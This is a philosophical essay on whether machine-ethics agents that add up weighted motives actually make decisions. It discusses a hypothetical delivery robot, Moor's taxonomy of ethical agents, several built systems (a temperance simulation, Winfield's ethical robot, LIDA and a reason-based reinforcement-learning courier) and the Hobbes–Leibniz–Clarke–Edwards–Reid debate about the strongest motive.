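# Whether artificial moral agents make decisions or only select the strongest modelled attraction

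## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Its products, called artificial moral agents, are programs or robots built to take moral considerations into account in what they do. Such an agent will eventually face a moral conflict, a situation in which moral considerations favour incompatible actions. One simple way to handle this is to give every option a number and have the program carry out the option with the highest. Whether a program like this decides anything is a question in the philosophy of action, and calling it an "artificial moral agent" doesn't settle the question. People disagree about the answer partly because they disagree about what deciding is.

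Suppose a delivery robot passes an injured stranger on its way to a customer. It can either keep its promise to arrive on time (K) or stop and help (H). Three forces act on it, each represented by a pair of numbers for how strongly it pushes towards K and towards H, in that order. Habit contributes (3, 0), because the robot has finished many rounds on time. Sympathy contributes (0, 1). Judged worth, which represents what seems worth doing after the robot has reasoned about the situation, contributes (0, 4). The program adds the pairs to get (3, 5), and the robot helps.

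Taking the forces away one at a time shows which of them the action depended on:

| Forces present | Sum for (K, H) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (3, 5) | Helps |
| Without habit | (0, 5) | Helps |
| Without sympathy | (3, 4) | Helps |
| Without judged worth | (3, 1) | Keeps the promise |

Only removing judged worth reverses the action, so in a clear but modest sense judged worth made the difference. The same procedure would find which of three weights tips a pair of scales, and nobody thinks the scales decided. The result also depends on the particular numbers. If sympathy were 4 as well, the robot would help whichever single force one removed, and if sympathy and judged worth were both 2, removing either would make it return to its round.

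An attraction, such as habit's 3, is a quantity in an agent that represents how strongly a consideration pushes the agent towards an option. A selection rule is the step that turns attractions into one action, here by taking the option with the highest total.

The robot and its numbers are only an illustration, but a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum does propose the design. The post is in all likelihood by Michele Campolo, an independent AI alignment researcher. It describes an agent moved by forces such as reflexes, learned habits and emotions. If *n* actions are available, each force is a list of *n* numbers, one for each action. The agent adds the lists and takes the action with the largest total. (The post sets ties aside for simplicity.) One of the forces is what seems to the agent worth doing, and reasoning can alter it. In the post's example, a hungry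 mammal in a maze with food at the exit comes across water and stops for a sip. Its hunger is stronger than its thirst, but reasoning has put the drink first for the moment.

The post leaves largely open how that reasoning works. Its author does not yet have a formal account of it and offers, as a rough stand-in, a language model that reads a description of the situation, reasons, and returns a list of numbers. So in the delivery robot's case, the addition is completely specified and takes one line of code, but the 4 could come from almost anything. Even the moral conflict is hard to find in the numbers, because the promise is a moral consideration and the only force behind K is habit. The (0, 4) may be the net result of weighing the promise against the injury, or the promise may never have been considered, and the sum is (3, 5) in both cases.

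The post also claims that an agent of this kind can reason its way to being a moral agent, meaning one that endorses its motives as well as having them. *Independent alignment of language models*, a more practical sequel, discusses existing AI systems and concedes that the framework of forces does not fit language models well. Applying a conclusion about the delivery robot to a chatbot would therefore require further argument.

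### The charge

To decide, in the sense that matters here, is to settle the question of what to do by forming an intention. A sceptic about the delivery robot can then argue as follows:

1. The program only finds the largest number.
2. Finding the largest number is not deciding.
3. So nothing in the program decides.

Much depends on what "only" means. A spreadsheet that returns the highest figure in a column of sales has found the largest number without settling what to do, so it is easy to agree that it has not decided anything. The robot's numbers, however, represent considerations in favour of courses of action, they would differ if the stranger were unhurt, and the largest of them sets the wheels going. On a strict reading of "only", it is therefore false that the program only finds the largest number. If "only" is read loosely enough to include these further features, the spreadsheet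 is no longer a fair example, and the sceptic has to hold that finding a maximum falls short of deciding even when the numbers stand for reasons and the result moves a body. That may well be right, and she could say that sensors and wheels just add more mechanism to what was already there, but the claim needs its own argument.

Four questions bear on the claim that the program only finds the largest number. The first is how working systems settle moral conflicts, since not all of them add up attractions. The second is whether the robot has alternatives in any relevant sense. A choice is a kind of decision, one between options that the agent itself represents as open to it, and a pair of numbers labelled K and H may or may not be such a representation. The third is whether the robot is reasons-responsive, meaning disposed to act differently when the reasons for and against an action differ.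 The fourth is what attitude it has to its own motives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a being whose desires move it to act and that has no preference about which of them does so. A wanton lacks second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. As described so far, the delivery robot is a wanton if it has desires at all.

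The claim that finding the largest number is not deciding raises other questions. People may also follow their strongest attraction, and if they do, either that is compatible with choosing or nobody chooses. Some test should also separate an agent from a device such as a thermostat, and the sceptic would have a problem if a program that finds maxima passed it. Ties are another difficulty, because they leave no single largest number to find. Picking is taking one of several options with no reason to prefer it to the others, as one does with identical tins on a shelf. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can also be comparable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which she calls parity. If real decisions happen mostly when comparing totals doesn't identify a best option, the robot's comparison of 5 with 3 is the wrong place to look for one. Someone could also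 accept that the robot goes through every step of a decision and still hold that it only simulates one, or that deciding requires experience.

A defender of the robot does not have to identify one part of it that decides. When a person decides to help a stranger, the person makes the decision, and it would be odd to require a smaller decider inside them. The conclusion that "nothing in the program decides" can still lead readers to look for a decision faculty, meaning whatever capacity or part of an agent makes its decisions. The obvious candidate is the line of code that compares 3 with 5, but that line seems very unlikely to qualify on its own.

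### What kind of moral agent the robot is

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor sorted machines by the role ethics plays in what they do. His classification shows how little the phrase "moral agent" can imply.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. The robotic camel jockeys of Qatar also qualify, because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

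An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground and a cash machine that has to give out the right amount.

An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done. It adjusts or interprets general principles to fit the case, and it can reach a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor thinks of it as acting *from* ethics, whereas lesser machines merely act in accordance with ethics, and he recommends that the field aim to build such agents.

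A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are his main example.

The delivery robot is an ethical impact agent on any account, because its behaviour affects whether a stranger gets help. Whether it is more than that depends on where the 4 came from. If an engineer wrote a line that adds 4 to H whenever the camera detects a person lying on the ground, the robot is an implicit agent, like the ground-warning device. If the 4 instead comes from applying general principles about promises and injuries to this street and this stranger, the robot looks like an explicit agent.

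Moor calls robots ethical decision-makers. He thinks it is often useful to describe a complex program as if it had beliefs, desires and intentions, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, and he adds that one can do so purely to predict what the program will do. He answers the objection that robots lack free will by saying that nobody claims this lack stops a chess program from playing championship chess; what matters is that it makes the right moves. This is a good defence of machine competence, but it gives less support to the claim that a machine decides, because a sceptic can agree that the program plays superb chess and still say that it only finds the best move.

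Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, deliberately put off the question. One of their puzzles, very close to the delivery robot's, is whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if this delays its owner's tasks, and whether the owner should be able to set the answer. They held that the engineering problem concerns only artificial morality, meaning ways of getting machines to "act as if they were moral agents", and that questions about whether a machine could be genuinely ethical or autonomous should wait. Their reason was practical. Driverless trains were already running, and a machine that unknowingly harms someone may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the person harmed. They disagreed about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, and saw that they could continue their work without agreeing.

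This is surely sensible for someone building a train controller, but it means that success in the project Allen and colleagues describe is not evidence either way about whether a machine makes decisions. A robot that reliably stops for injured strangers meets their standard, whatever process makes it stop.

Other definitions of moral agency omit some of the harder conditions. The chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* treats as a moral agent anything one can correctly interpret as performing actions with good or evil impact, and it concludes that there is room for artificial ones without free will, mental states or responsibility. An intention is ordinarily a mental state, so a moral agent without mental states would never decide anything. Semler (2025) sets stricter conditions in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She lists four capacities necessary for moral agency, including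 action, the possession of moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons, and argues that none requires consciousness. If she is right, the robot's presumed lack of experience would not by itself rule out its acting for moral reasons.

### Decision and its neighbours

Decision is easy to confuse with four other things, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another.

An output is whatever a system produces, such as a calculator's total, a sentence, or a signal to a motor. If the robot's screen shows "H", that is an output, but it may or may not result from a decision.

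An action is something an agent does, and actions and decisions can each occur without the other. Someone can decide on Monday to apologise on Friday and lose their nerve on Thursday. Someone who locks the front door while thinking about lunch has acted without settling any question about the door. The Monday case also shows that an intention, unlike a mere preference, lasts and keeps the matter closed unless something reopens it. Nothing in the bare force-vector design does this. If the robot adds up its forces afresh every second, and the pull of habit climbs from 3 to 6 as the deadline approaches, the sum becomes (6, 5) and the robot leaves the stranger half bandaged. An engineer could fix that by making the robot store its selection and stick to it. A fair way to state the dispute is to ask whether that stored selection would be an intention.

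Free will is, roughly, the control over one's conduct that moral responsibility is thought to require, and many philosophers think it includes the ability to do otherwise. An addict can decide to take a drug even if that decision is not free. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Compatibilists believe that people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny it. The robot's program is deterministic in the narrower sense that the same three pairs always lead to the same action, but adding a random number generator would only make the robot harder to predict.

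Moral responsibility means being a fit target for praise or blame. A three-year-old can decide to grab a toy without being responsible in the way an adult would be, and a driver who falls asleep at the wheel may be responsible for a crash that nobody decided to cause. So even if blaming a robot would be silly, that doesn't prove the robot failed to decide.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, uses "decide" differently in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He treats deciding as a computational activity that can be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgement, not calculation. By these definitions, the delivery robot decides but does not choose. His "deciding" is what the terms above call applying a selection rule, and the sceptic does not deny that the robot does that. Weizenbaum therefore agrees with the sceptic in substance, even though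 the robot decides in his sense of the word.

Weizenbaum's contrast between deciding and choosing is hard to apply to the robot because one of the three forces is supposed to be a judgement. If the process that produced the 4 is a judgement, then the robot both chooses and decides, since it makes a judgement and then uses it in a calculation. If the 4 came from further arithmetic, Weizenbaum would presumably say that the robot made no judgement at all.

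## How built agents settle a moral conflict

The delivery robot settles its conflict in one step, by adding and comparing. Most agents that people have built, or at least designed in detail, take more steps. This section examines four of them: a simulated forager that learns not to overeat, a wheeled robot that steers other robots away from a hole, a model of human thinking in which proposals meet objections, and a simulated courier that works out its obligations from rules. In each design, some step rules out every action but one, and the inputs to that step matter.

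### A forager that learns to refuse food

Lasquety-Reyes (2019), in *Towards Computer Simulations of Virtue Ethics*, set out to simulate temperance, the virtue of moderation in food, drink and sex. He started from Sugarscape, a well-known simulation in which agents wander over a grid collecting sugar and die if they run out. In his version, each agent has a health value that drops every turn, and each patch of food holds one, two or three units. Eating one unit adds 1 to the agent's health and eating two adds 2, but eating three makes it ill and subtracts 1. A custom forbids eating more than one unit at a time, and agents punish any violation they see. Only eating two units presents a small moral conflict, because it benefits the eater but breaks the custom.

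When a patch comes into view, the program works out four scores:

- *Physical.* This is hunger. It is 0 at full health (10 or more) and rises in steps to 3 when health falls below 4.
- *Emotional.* This is desire, and it equals the number of units in the patch. For three-unit patches, the program subtracts the number of times such food has made the agent ill.
- *Cognitive.* The agent learns rules such as "2 units of food is very good for me" and "2 units of food is bad for the community". Each relevant experience adds to a rule's weight, and the score is the weights in favour minus the weights against.
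- *Social.* This is 1 for a single unit. For larger amounts it is minus the number of past punishments. The program then multiplies it by "social pressure", which grows a little (by 0.2, for example) each time the agent eats in company.

The program adds the four scores. If the total is above 0, the agent goes for the food, and otherwise it ignores it. Strictly speaking, then, no single motive wins. Lasquety-Reyes works through an agent's first three encounters with a three-unit patch:

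| Encounter | Physical | Emotional | Cognitive | Social | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Eats |
| Second | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Eats |
| Third | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | Ignores it |

By the third encounter, he says, the agent has learned temperance with respect to this food. Its refusal depended on the learned rules, which are reflected in the cognitive score. Without that score the total would be 2 and the agent would eat. If only the social score were removed, the total would be 0 and the agent would still refuse.

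This fits the theory behind the model less well than it might seem. Lasquety-Reyes criticizes simpler simulations that represent a virtue as a single number, because Aristotle and Aquinas think reason rules the appetites as a monarch rules subjects who can rebel. In his own model, though, the cognitive score is just one of four numbers added together and has no authority over the others, so the agent eats if its hunger is high enough.

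The agent treats any patch with a total above 0 as acceptable. If several acceptable patches are in view, it picks one at random rather than following its strongest attraction, so a patch with a total of 10 has the same chance of being picked as a patch with a total of 1.

The programmer chose the scales, and they strongly affect what the agent does. In *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (2023), Lasquety-Reyes asks of an earlier, utilitarian simulation why a certain harm should reduce its victim's health by 70 units and not 100 or 150. One could ask the same about the scales here. Hunger never scores more than 3, but punishments add up without limit. One of his example agents has suffered three punishments for eating two units, and its scores come to 2 + 2 + 0 − 6 = −2, so it leaves the food alone. If the same agent were about to starve, its hunger would rise only from 2 to 3, for a total of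 −1. It would still refuse a meal that could save its life, even with nobody watching, because the social score counts past punishments whether or not anyone is present.

An agent's early experience also affects how it settles the conflict. In one run on a small grid, an agent tried both of the larger amounts early on and ate only single units from its eighth meal onwards. On a larger grid, where agents met less often, another agent ate several two-unit meals without being seen. By the time the punishments started, its rule in favour of two units carried so much weight that it kept eating them. Lasquety-Reyes leaves open whether this second agent is virtuous.

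### A robot that simulates before it moves

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot an internal model of itself and its surroundings, which Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, calls a consequence engine. Before moving, the robot uses it to simulate its possible next actions and predict how each would affect itself and others nearby. They showed that the robot would sometimes put itself at risk to keep a second robot from harm. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this version divided its surroundings into discrete positions and evaluated every possible action, whereas a later version, on humanoid robots, evaluated only a sample of them.

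In the experiment, other small robots played humans heading for a hole in the ground. The ethical robot could save a "human" by driving towards it, because the "human" would swerve to avoid a collision. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how the program scored each action with a weighted sum of four things: how close the action would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would put the robot in danger, whether it would leave a "human" in danger, and how close it would bring the robot to the "humans". Elektor, an electronics magazine, reports a stricter principle, that saving the "human" takes precedence over all other actions even if this harms the robot. A weighted sum can satisfy that principle only if human danger is weighted so heavily that the other three terms together can never outweigh it.

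It can be hard to say which component determines the robot's action. In *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, a post on the website Robohub, Winfield describes a safety architecture in which the robot generates possible actions, tests them in its internal model and inhibits the unsafe ones. The robot's controller then picks from the rest in its usual way. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) similarly interprets a consequence engine of this kind as ruling out actions rather than prescribing them. On this reading, the controller makes the selection. But the engine does more than veto once the program gives every action a score that includes danger to "humans". If a "human" is rolling towards the hole, the scores can favour one action and leave the controller little to select.

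The robot diverted the "human" every time when only one was in danger, but it had more difficulty when two were in danger at once. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, shows a run in which the robot rescues neither, which he blames on "dithering".

The likely cause is that the robot keeps reconsidering. The survey describes an engine that runs every few seconds and can replace the goals it has just created if the world has changed. As two "humans" roll towards a hole, their positions change constantly, and a small difference can switch the better target from one to the other within moments. Each comparison may be correct, but the score has no term for having already started towards one of them, so Winfield's robot has the same weakness as a delivery robot that adds up its forces afresh every second.

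In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield calls his robot an ethical zombie that "cannot choose how to behave", because hard-coded rules for minimising harm compel its decisions. Yet he also classes it as an explicit ethical agent, the third of Moor's four categories, because he counts predicting and evaluating consequences as reasoning about ethics. He quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thinks that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, consequences, and that one can say this without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered. Her view seems about right. Winfield evidently thinks that a machine can make decisions without choosing, but his reason, that the rules compel the robot, would need a good deal of defence, since people's characters may compel them too.

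The robot also does not set its own weights. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot knows which of two buttons is correct and can help a human reach it. Changing one line of the program made the helpful robot competitive or aggressive, while the mechanism for predicting consequences stayed the same.

### Proposals, objections and a timer

LIDA is a general model of human cognition that the computer scientist Stan Franklin's group has been turning into software. Wallach, Franklin and Allen explain in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* how an agent built on LIDA would deal with a moral problem. Only parts of LIDA were running when they wrote the paper, so their account is mostly a design, and they report no test of it on a moral problem.

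LIDA follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for attention. It broadcasts whatever wins to all the other processes, then selects an action. This cycle of sensing, attending and acting repeats five to ten times a second in humans. Within a cycle, possible actions compete by activation, a number that depends on how well an action fits the situation and on the feelings associated with it. Wallach and colleagues think that most actions, including most that involve morality, result from a single cycle. An agent deliberates over many cycles when a situation seems new.

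LIDA's model of deliberation is based on the "ideomotor" theory that William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, published in 1890. In this theory, the idea of an action leads to the action unless a contrary idea prevents it. James's example was getting out of bed on a cold morning. The example used for LIDA is a thirsty person choosing a drink. The person thinks of orange juice but objects that it is too sweet, then thinks of beer but objects that it is too early in the day. The person then thinks that juice is nutritious, has no further objection, and chooses it. LIDA implements these proposers, objectors and supporters as codelets, which are small special-purpose programs, and adds a timekeeper.

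Wallach and colleagues' moral example is an employee who feels like copying the company's expensive Photoshop software onto a home computer. In LIDA this would go as follows:

1. A proposer codelet wins the competition for attention, and LIDA broadcasts the idea of copying the software.
2. The broadcast triggers a deliberation routine, which starts a timer and writes the proposal into working memory.
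3. Memory links copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal".
4. An objector codelet combines the two into the thought that copying would be stealing. When this wins attention, the timer stops and resets.
5. A supporter codelet brings up the fact that the copy would be useful for company work. The timer starts again, with slightly less time on it than before.
6. Another objection follows, that the employee would use the copy for personal projects as well, and the timer stops again.

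If the timer ever runs out without a fresh objection, the proposal enters the ordinary competition between actions with a very high activation and, barring an emergency, wins. This competition makes the final selection, as it does for everything else LIDA does, and deliberation works by giving one competitor an overwhelming advantage. LIDA takes from James the idea that deliberation ends when the objections stop. No step adds up the reasons for copying and compares them with the reasons against.

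A codelet, whether it is a proposer, an objector or a supporter, loses some activation each time it gets attention. An objection can therefore drop out because it has come up too often, even if nothing has answered it. The shrinking timer has a similar effect, and it shrinks faster as a deadline approaches. A strong rule can outlast a weak proposal, and then the agent has to come up with something else (buying a second licence, perhaps). But Wallach and colleagues accept that decay and time pressure can also push through an inadequate response. They wanted a further process, which nobody had built, to monitor the deliberation and cut it short by choosing an alternative, which seems closer to making a decision.

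People also stop listening to objections they have heard repeatedly. LIDA can learn from such episodes. If the rule against stealing comes up often enough in connection with software, the agent forms a more specific rule against copying without a licence. This can keep a proposal to copy software from arising, so that there is no conflict to deliberate about.

Wallach and colleagues say that a selected action represents the agent's "current intention", meaning what it intends to do next. They apply the word to much more than the result of settling a question, because LIDA selects an action in every cycle, including when it unconsciously selects a left turn on a familiar drive. So even if a decision settles what to do by forming an intention, having intentions in this sense doesn't make LIDA a decider by definition. Wallach and colleagues expect moral philosophers to object that their agent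 lacks autonomy or a will, and they don't try to rebut this.

### Rules, ranks and a judge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, are suspicious of putting numbers on moral reasons. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They argue that making such a program moral by rewarding good behaviour presupposes that moral quality can be quantified and leaves the agent's actions without an explicit justification. Their agent learns its job from rewards, while a separate module works out its obligations from reasons. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of this agent in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

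The agent's job is to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some of them fall into the water, where they will drown without help. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, that person can fall in as well. The agent has, or can learn, two default rules, which are rules that hold unless something overrides them:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

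The philosopher John Horty devised a logic that turns such rules into obligations. Given a set *S* of rules that the agent might act on, a rule is *triggered* if its condition holds. It is *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of the rules in *S* together contradict its conclusion. It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with a higher priority contradicts its conclusion. *S* is a "proper scenario" if it contains exactly the rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The agent's obligations are the conclusions of the rules in a proper scenario.

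Suppose that someone is drowning and someone else is on the bridge, blocking the agent's way. The agent cannot both wait and rescue. If rescuing has priority, the rescue rule defeats the rule about waiting, and the only proper scenario contains the rescue rule alone. If neither rule has priority, there are two proper scenarios, one containing each rule, and the agent picks one at random. A set with both rules is not a proper scenario because the rules conflict, and the empty set is not one because it leaves out rules that nothing excludes.

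This still doesn't determine the agent's next move. If the random pick favours waiting, the module forbids the one move that would take the agent onto the bridge. The agent can still go left, right or up, stay put, or try to pull someone out, and it takes whichever of these has the highest estimated value for delivering the package. In Dargasz's example, while someone is drowning, the agent goes left because that brings it closer to the delivery point. If the random pick favours rescuing, then in Dargasz's version a separately trained neural network takes control and supplies the next move.

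Dargasz explains the random pick as a way to avoid inaction, and mentions Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. The random pick might not prevent dithering, though, because the algorithm as written chooses again at every time step and doesn't store the result. As long as both scenarios remain available, the agent could wait, set off, and wait again.

A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, is meant to stop the agent from choosing at random between conflicting rules. If the agent violates an obligation, the judge names the obligation and the reason for it, for example, that the agent should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it, and ranks it above every rule it acted on in that scenario. Oddly, this means the agent learns priorities only from its mistakes.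 If it happens to pick the rescue and the judge approves, the judge reports nothing, so the two rules stay unranked and the agent picks at random again next time.

For her main experiment, Dargasz used a hard-coded judge that favoured rescuing. After training the agent with this judge, she ran 1,000 test episodes, and the agent delivered the package in all of them. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued someone each time. It detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. By then the agent had learned that rescuing comes first, so none of these pushes came from a random choice. Dargasz considers this ranking arguably sound, at least if nobody can tell how long the drowning person will last or how likely a collision is to knock the other person in.

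The results show that the agent followed its ranking, which is impressive for a program that also had to learn how to move. They are weaker evidence for the ranking itself, which came from the judge. The ranking is also crude, because the rule about waiting has the same condition whether one person is on the bridge or three, so extra people wouldn't strengthen the reason to wait. The judge and the agent could also share a ranking and still disagree about what to do, because the judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, while the agent's network had learned only to avoid actual pushes.

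### Comparing the four

| Design | Attractions | Options | Changes to its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperance simulation | Four scores, added together | Pursue or ignore, one patch at a time | Yes, through meals, illness and punishment |
| Winfield's robot | A weighted sum for each action | Possible actions with predicted outcomes | No |
| LIDA | Activations | Proposals, as they come to mind | Yes, by learning (partly built) |
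| Reason-based agent | None for moral reasons, which it only ranks; estimated rewards for moves | Obligations and the moves that fit them | Yes, but it changes the ranking only when the judge objects |

The sceptic's charge was that the program only finds the largest number. Winfield's robot comes closest to this. The forager checks whether a total is above 0 and may then pick at random, LIDA waits for objections to stop before its actions compete, and the courier applies a ranking before it compares any values. So the charge, taken literally, is false of several agents designed for moral conflicts. This needn't worry the sceptic much, since checking a threshold or running down a timer doesn't sound any more like deciding than finding a maximum does. But she has to explain what all these procedures lack, and it isn't enough to say that a program is just adding up numbers.

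The four agents also differ in how much they represent. Winfield's robot represents its options most fully, because it predicts the outcome of each one, and it is also the only one of the four that cannot change its weights. The forager changes its weights constantly, but it never compares one patch with another. As implemented, none of the four can conclude that a weight is wrong and reject it for that reason. Wallach and colleagues want LIDA to reconsider its moral rules eventually, but they say that this goes beyond anything they have implemented.

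The forager's program contains a function called "decision", but that function doesn't fully determine the action. It computes the total for a patch, and a separate step picks at random between acceptable patches. The consequence engine and the courier's reasoning module are better candidates for a decision faculty because they are separate components. But each adds moral considerations to a controller that can already select actions. Without its consequence engine, Winfield's robot could still drive to its goal, and without the reasoning module the courier could still deliver packages, although it would push people into the water on the way. LIDA has no special component even for moral considerations. Wallach and colleagues deny that moral judgement comes from one or two dedicated mechanisms, and LIDA uses the same timer to end the moral argument about Photoshop and the argument about orange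 juice.

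## Whether following the strongest attraction rules out choosing

The sceptic has to explain what is missing from a procedure in which the strongest attraction wins. Philosophers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had almost the same argument about people, using the terms "appetites" or "motives" instead of "attractions". Some thought that a person's strongest motive always prevails and that this is compatible with choosing. Their opponents replied that if the strongest motive always prevailed, nobody would ever choose anything.

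### Appetites and weights

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published an early version of the first view in *Leviathan* (1651). He describes deliberation as an alternation of appetites and aversions towards an action, which lasts until the person either does the thing or thinks it impossible. The will is "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". Hobbes says explicitly that the will is an act of willing and not a faculty, so his account includes no decision faculty to look for. Other animals also have alternating appetites, so in his view they deliberate and therefore have wills. In the book's introduction, he asks why one may not say that watches and other automata have "an artificial life".

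Hobbes's will is the *last* appetite before acting, which need not be the strongest. Suppose the delivery robot takes a few seconds to work out what seems worth doing, and its total is (3, 1) until it finishes and (3, 5) afterwards. If it has to commit itself at a junction before it finishes, the last total before it acts is (3, 1), and it leaves the stranger behind, even though its judgement would have changed the outcome had it come in time.

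The comparison between motives and weights became famous through letters that the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz exchanged in 1715 and 1716 with Samuel Clarke, an English theologian and ally of Isaac Newton. Leibniz thought that everything, including God's choices, has a sufficient reason. In the correspondence, published in 1717, Clarke objects that this view leads to "universal necessity and fate", because it makes motives act on the will as weights act on a balance.

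Leibniz took the opposite view from Clarke, and in his third letter he based God's power of choosing on God's having a reason for the choice. He thought a will that operated without reasons would be blind and not free. In his fifth letter, he accepted that motives work in a mind much as weights do in a balance, but denied that fatality follows. He also thought the comparison misleading in one respect, since a weight pushes on the scales from outside, whereas motives are the mind's own dispositions to act.

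Clarke, in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, insisted that there is no "similitude" between a balance and a mind. A balance is entirely passive, but a mind "not only is acted upon, but acts also". Leibniz died before he could respond. Clarke's distinction is intuitive, but it is hard to say what a mind does when it "acts also". The delivery robot's three forces are inside the robot and turn its wheels, which is already more than a pair of scales does. Clarke clearly meant something more, that a mind can start an action itself and doesn't just pass on a push.

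In *Freedom of the Will* (1754), the American theologian Jonathan Edwards defended the view that the will always follows the strongest motive. He counted as a person's motive everything that moves them to will something, whether one consideration or several together. The robot's forces also combine. If forces of 3 and 2 favour keeping the promise and a single force of 4 favours helping, the promise wins by 5 to 4, even though the strongest single force favours helping.

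Edwards defined a motive's strength as its tendency to move the will *before* the act of will. This depends on how good the option appears, how near and vivid it is, and the person's state of mind. A drunkard with a glass in front of him may know that he will regret drinking, but the present pleasure seems greater to him. He still does what he wills when he drinks, and Edwards thought that liberty in the ordinary sense requires nothing more. He added that a will cannot make itself free by choosing its own choices, because each choice would then need an earlier one. The series would either have no beginning or begin with something the person did not choose.

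### Reid's objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that it would be hard to name "a more striking analogy between body and mind" than the balance, but three years later he argued that the defenders of necessity had relied on it too much. In *The Liberty of Moral Agents*, Reid says that motives are neither causes nor agents. They are more like advice, which would be pointless if the person receiving it had no power to take it or leave it. Reid defined moral liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will", and as Boeker explains in *Active Powers of the Human Mind*, he understood action as the exertion of active power. On this view, the person rather than the motives produces the action.

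Reid also argued that nobody had given a clear meaning to the claim that the strongest motive always prevails:

1. To find out whether the strongest motive always prevails, one needs a way to tell which motive is strongest. This is easy when the motives differ only in quantity, since a bribe of a thousand pounds is stronger than a bribe of a hundred. It is much harder to compare money with fame, or duty with self-interest.
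2. Either one measures strength by which motive prevails, or one uses some other standard.
3. If one measures it by which motive prevails, the claim means only that "the strongest motive is the strongest motive", and nothing follows from it.
4. A defender may say that strength is the *cause* of prevailing, and that one infers it from the effect, as one infers which weight is heavier from the way the scales tip. But this assumes that motives are the only causes of action, which is what the defender had to prove.
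5. So until someone finds a measure of strength that is separate from success, nobody can know whether the claim is true.

He compares contrary motives to lawyers on opposite sides of a case. It would be silly to conclude that the winning lawyer must be the more powerful speaker, since the judge decided the verdict.

Reid then suggests two measures of his own. One is how much effort it takes to resist a motive, which suits the appetites people share with other animals. The other is how much a motive ought rationally to count. By either measure, the strongest motive sometimes loses. Someone who resists a temptation often acts on the motive with less felt pull, and someone who gives in acts against the better reason. Archibald Alexander, another American theologian, accepted the distinction in a chapter called *The Division of Motives, Into Rational and Animal*. He took Reid to mean that the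 two kinds of motive are too different to compare in influence, so the mind has to determine between them.

Edwards's definition avoids step 3, because a tendency can exist before it has any effect, but it may not avoid step 4. One could estimate the strength of someone's motives from a hundred past choices and then predict the next one. Because the prediction could fail, the claim would no longer be empty. But a successful prediction would show only that the person reliably acts on those motives, and Reid accepted that people can often predict actions from motives. He thought that free people would generally do what pleased them most or seemed best for them, and so would still be fairly predictable.

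### Reading the strengths off a program

Reid's circle is easy to avoid with the delivery robot, because an engineer can measure the strength of an attraction separately from its success, as step 5 requires. The engineer can pause the program before it selects anything, read the totals of 3 and 5, and predict that the robot will help. The claim that the strongest attraction prevails can also be false of a program. Lasquety-Reyes's forager picks at random among the patches that score above 0, and a bug could make the delivery robot carry out the option with the lower total.

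The numbers count as strengths only if the selection rule favours larger ones. If it favoured smaller numbers, habit's 3 would be a push away from the customer. This circularity is harmless because the rule gives the numbers their meaning in general, and we can then use them to predict what happens in each case. Similarly, a car's horsepower describes what its engine can do, and one can know it before a race without knowing who will win.

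The robot also has the common scale that Reid could not find in people. Habit resembles one of his animal motives and judged worth resembles a rational one, but the program scores both in points and adds them. This makes it possible to compare them, but it doesn't make the comparison a good one, because the designer had to decide how many points of habit equal a point of judgement, and nothing about promises or injuries determines the answer.

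The sceptic should be happier with step 4. Reid complained that his opponents assumed that motives are the only causes of action. No such assumption is needed for the robot, because anyone can see from its code that the three pairs of numbers and the selection rule determine the result. If Reid is right that such a being is purely passive, his argument protects human freedom but implies that the robot has none.

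### The parity argument

The robot's defender can reply by bringing people back in:

1. An agent that selects its actions by the strength of its attractions does not choose them.
2. Human beings select their actions by the strength of their attractions.
3. So human beings do not choose their actions.

A few people may accept the conclusion, but that would not help the sceptic, who wanted to say that the robot lacks something people have. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one of the premises.

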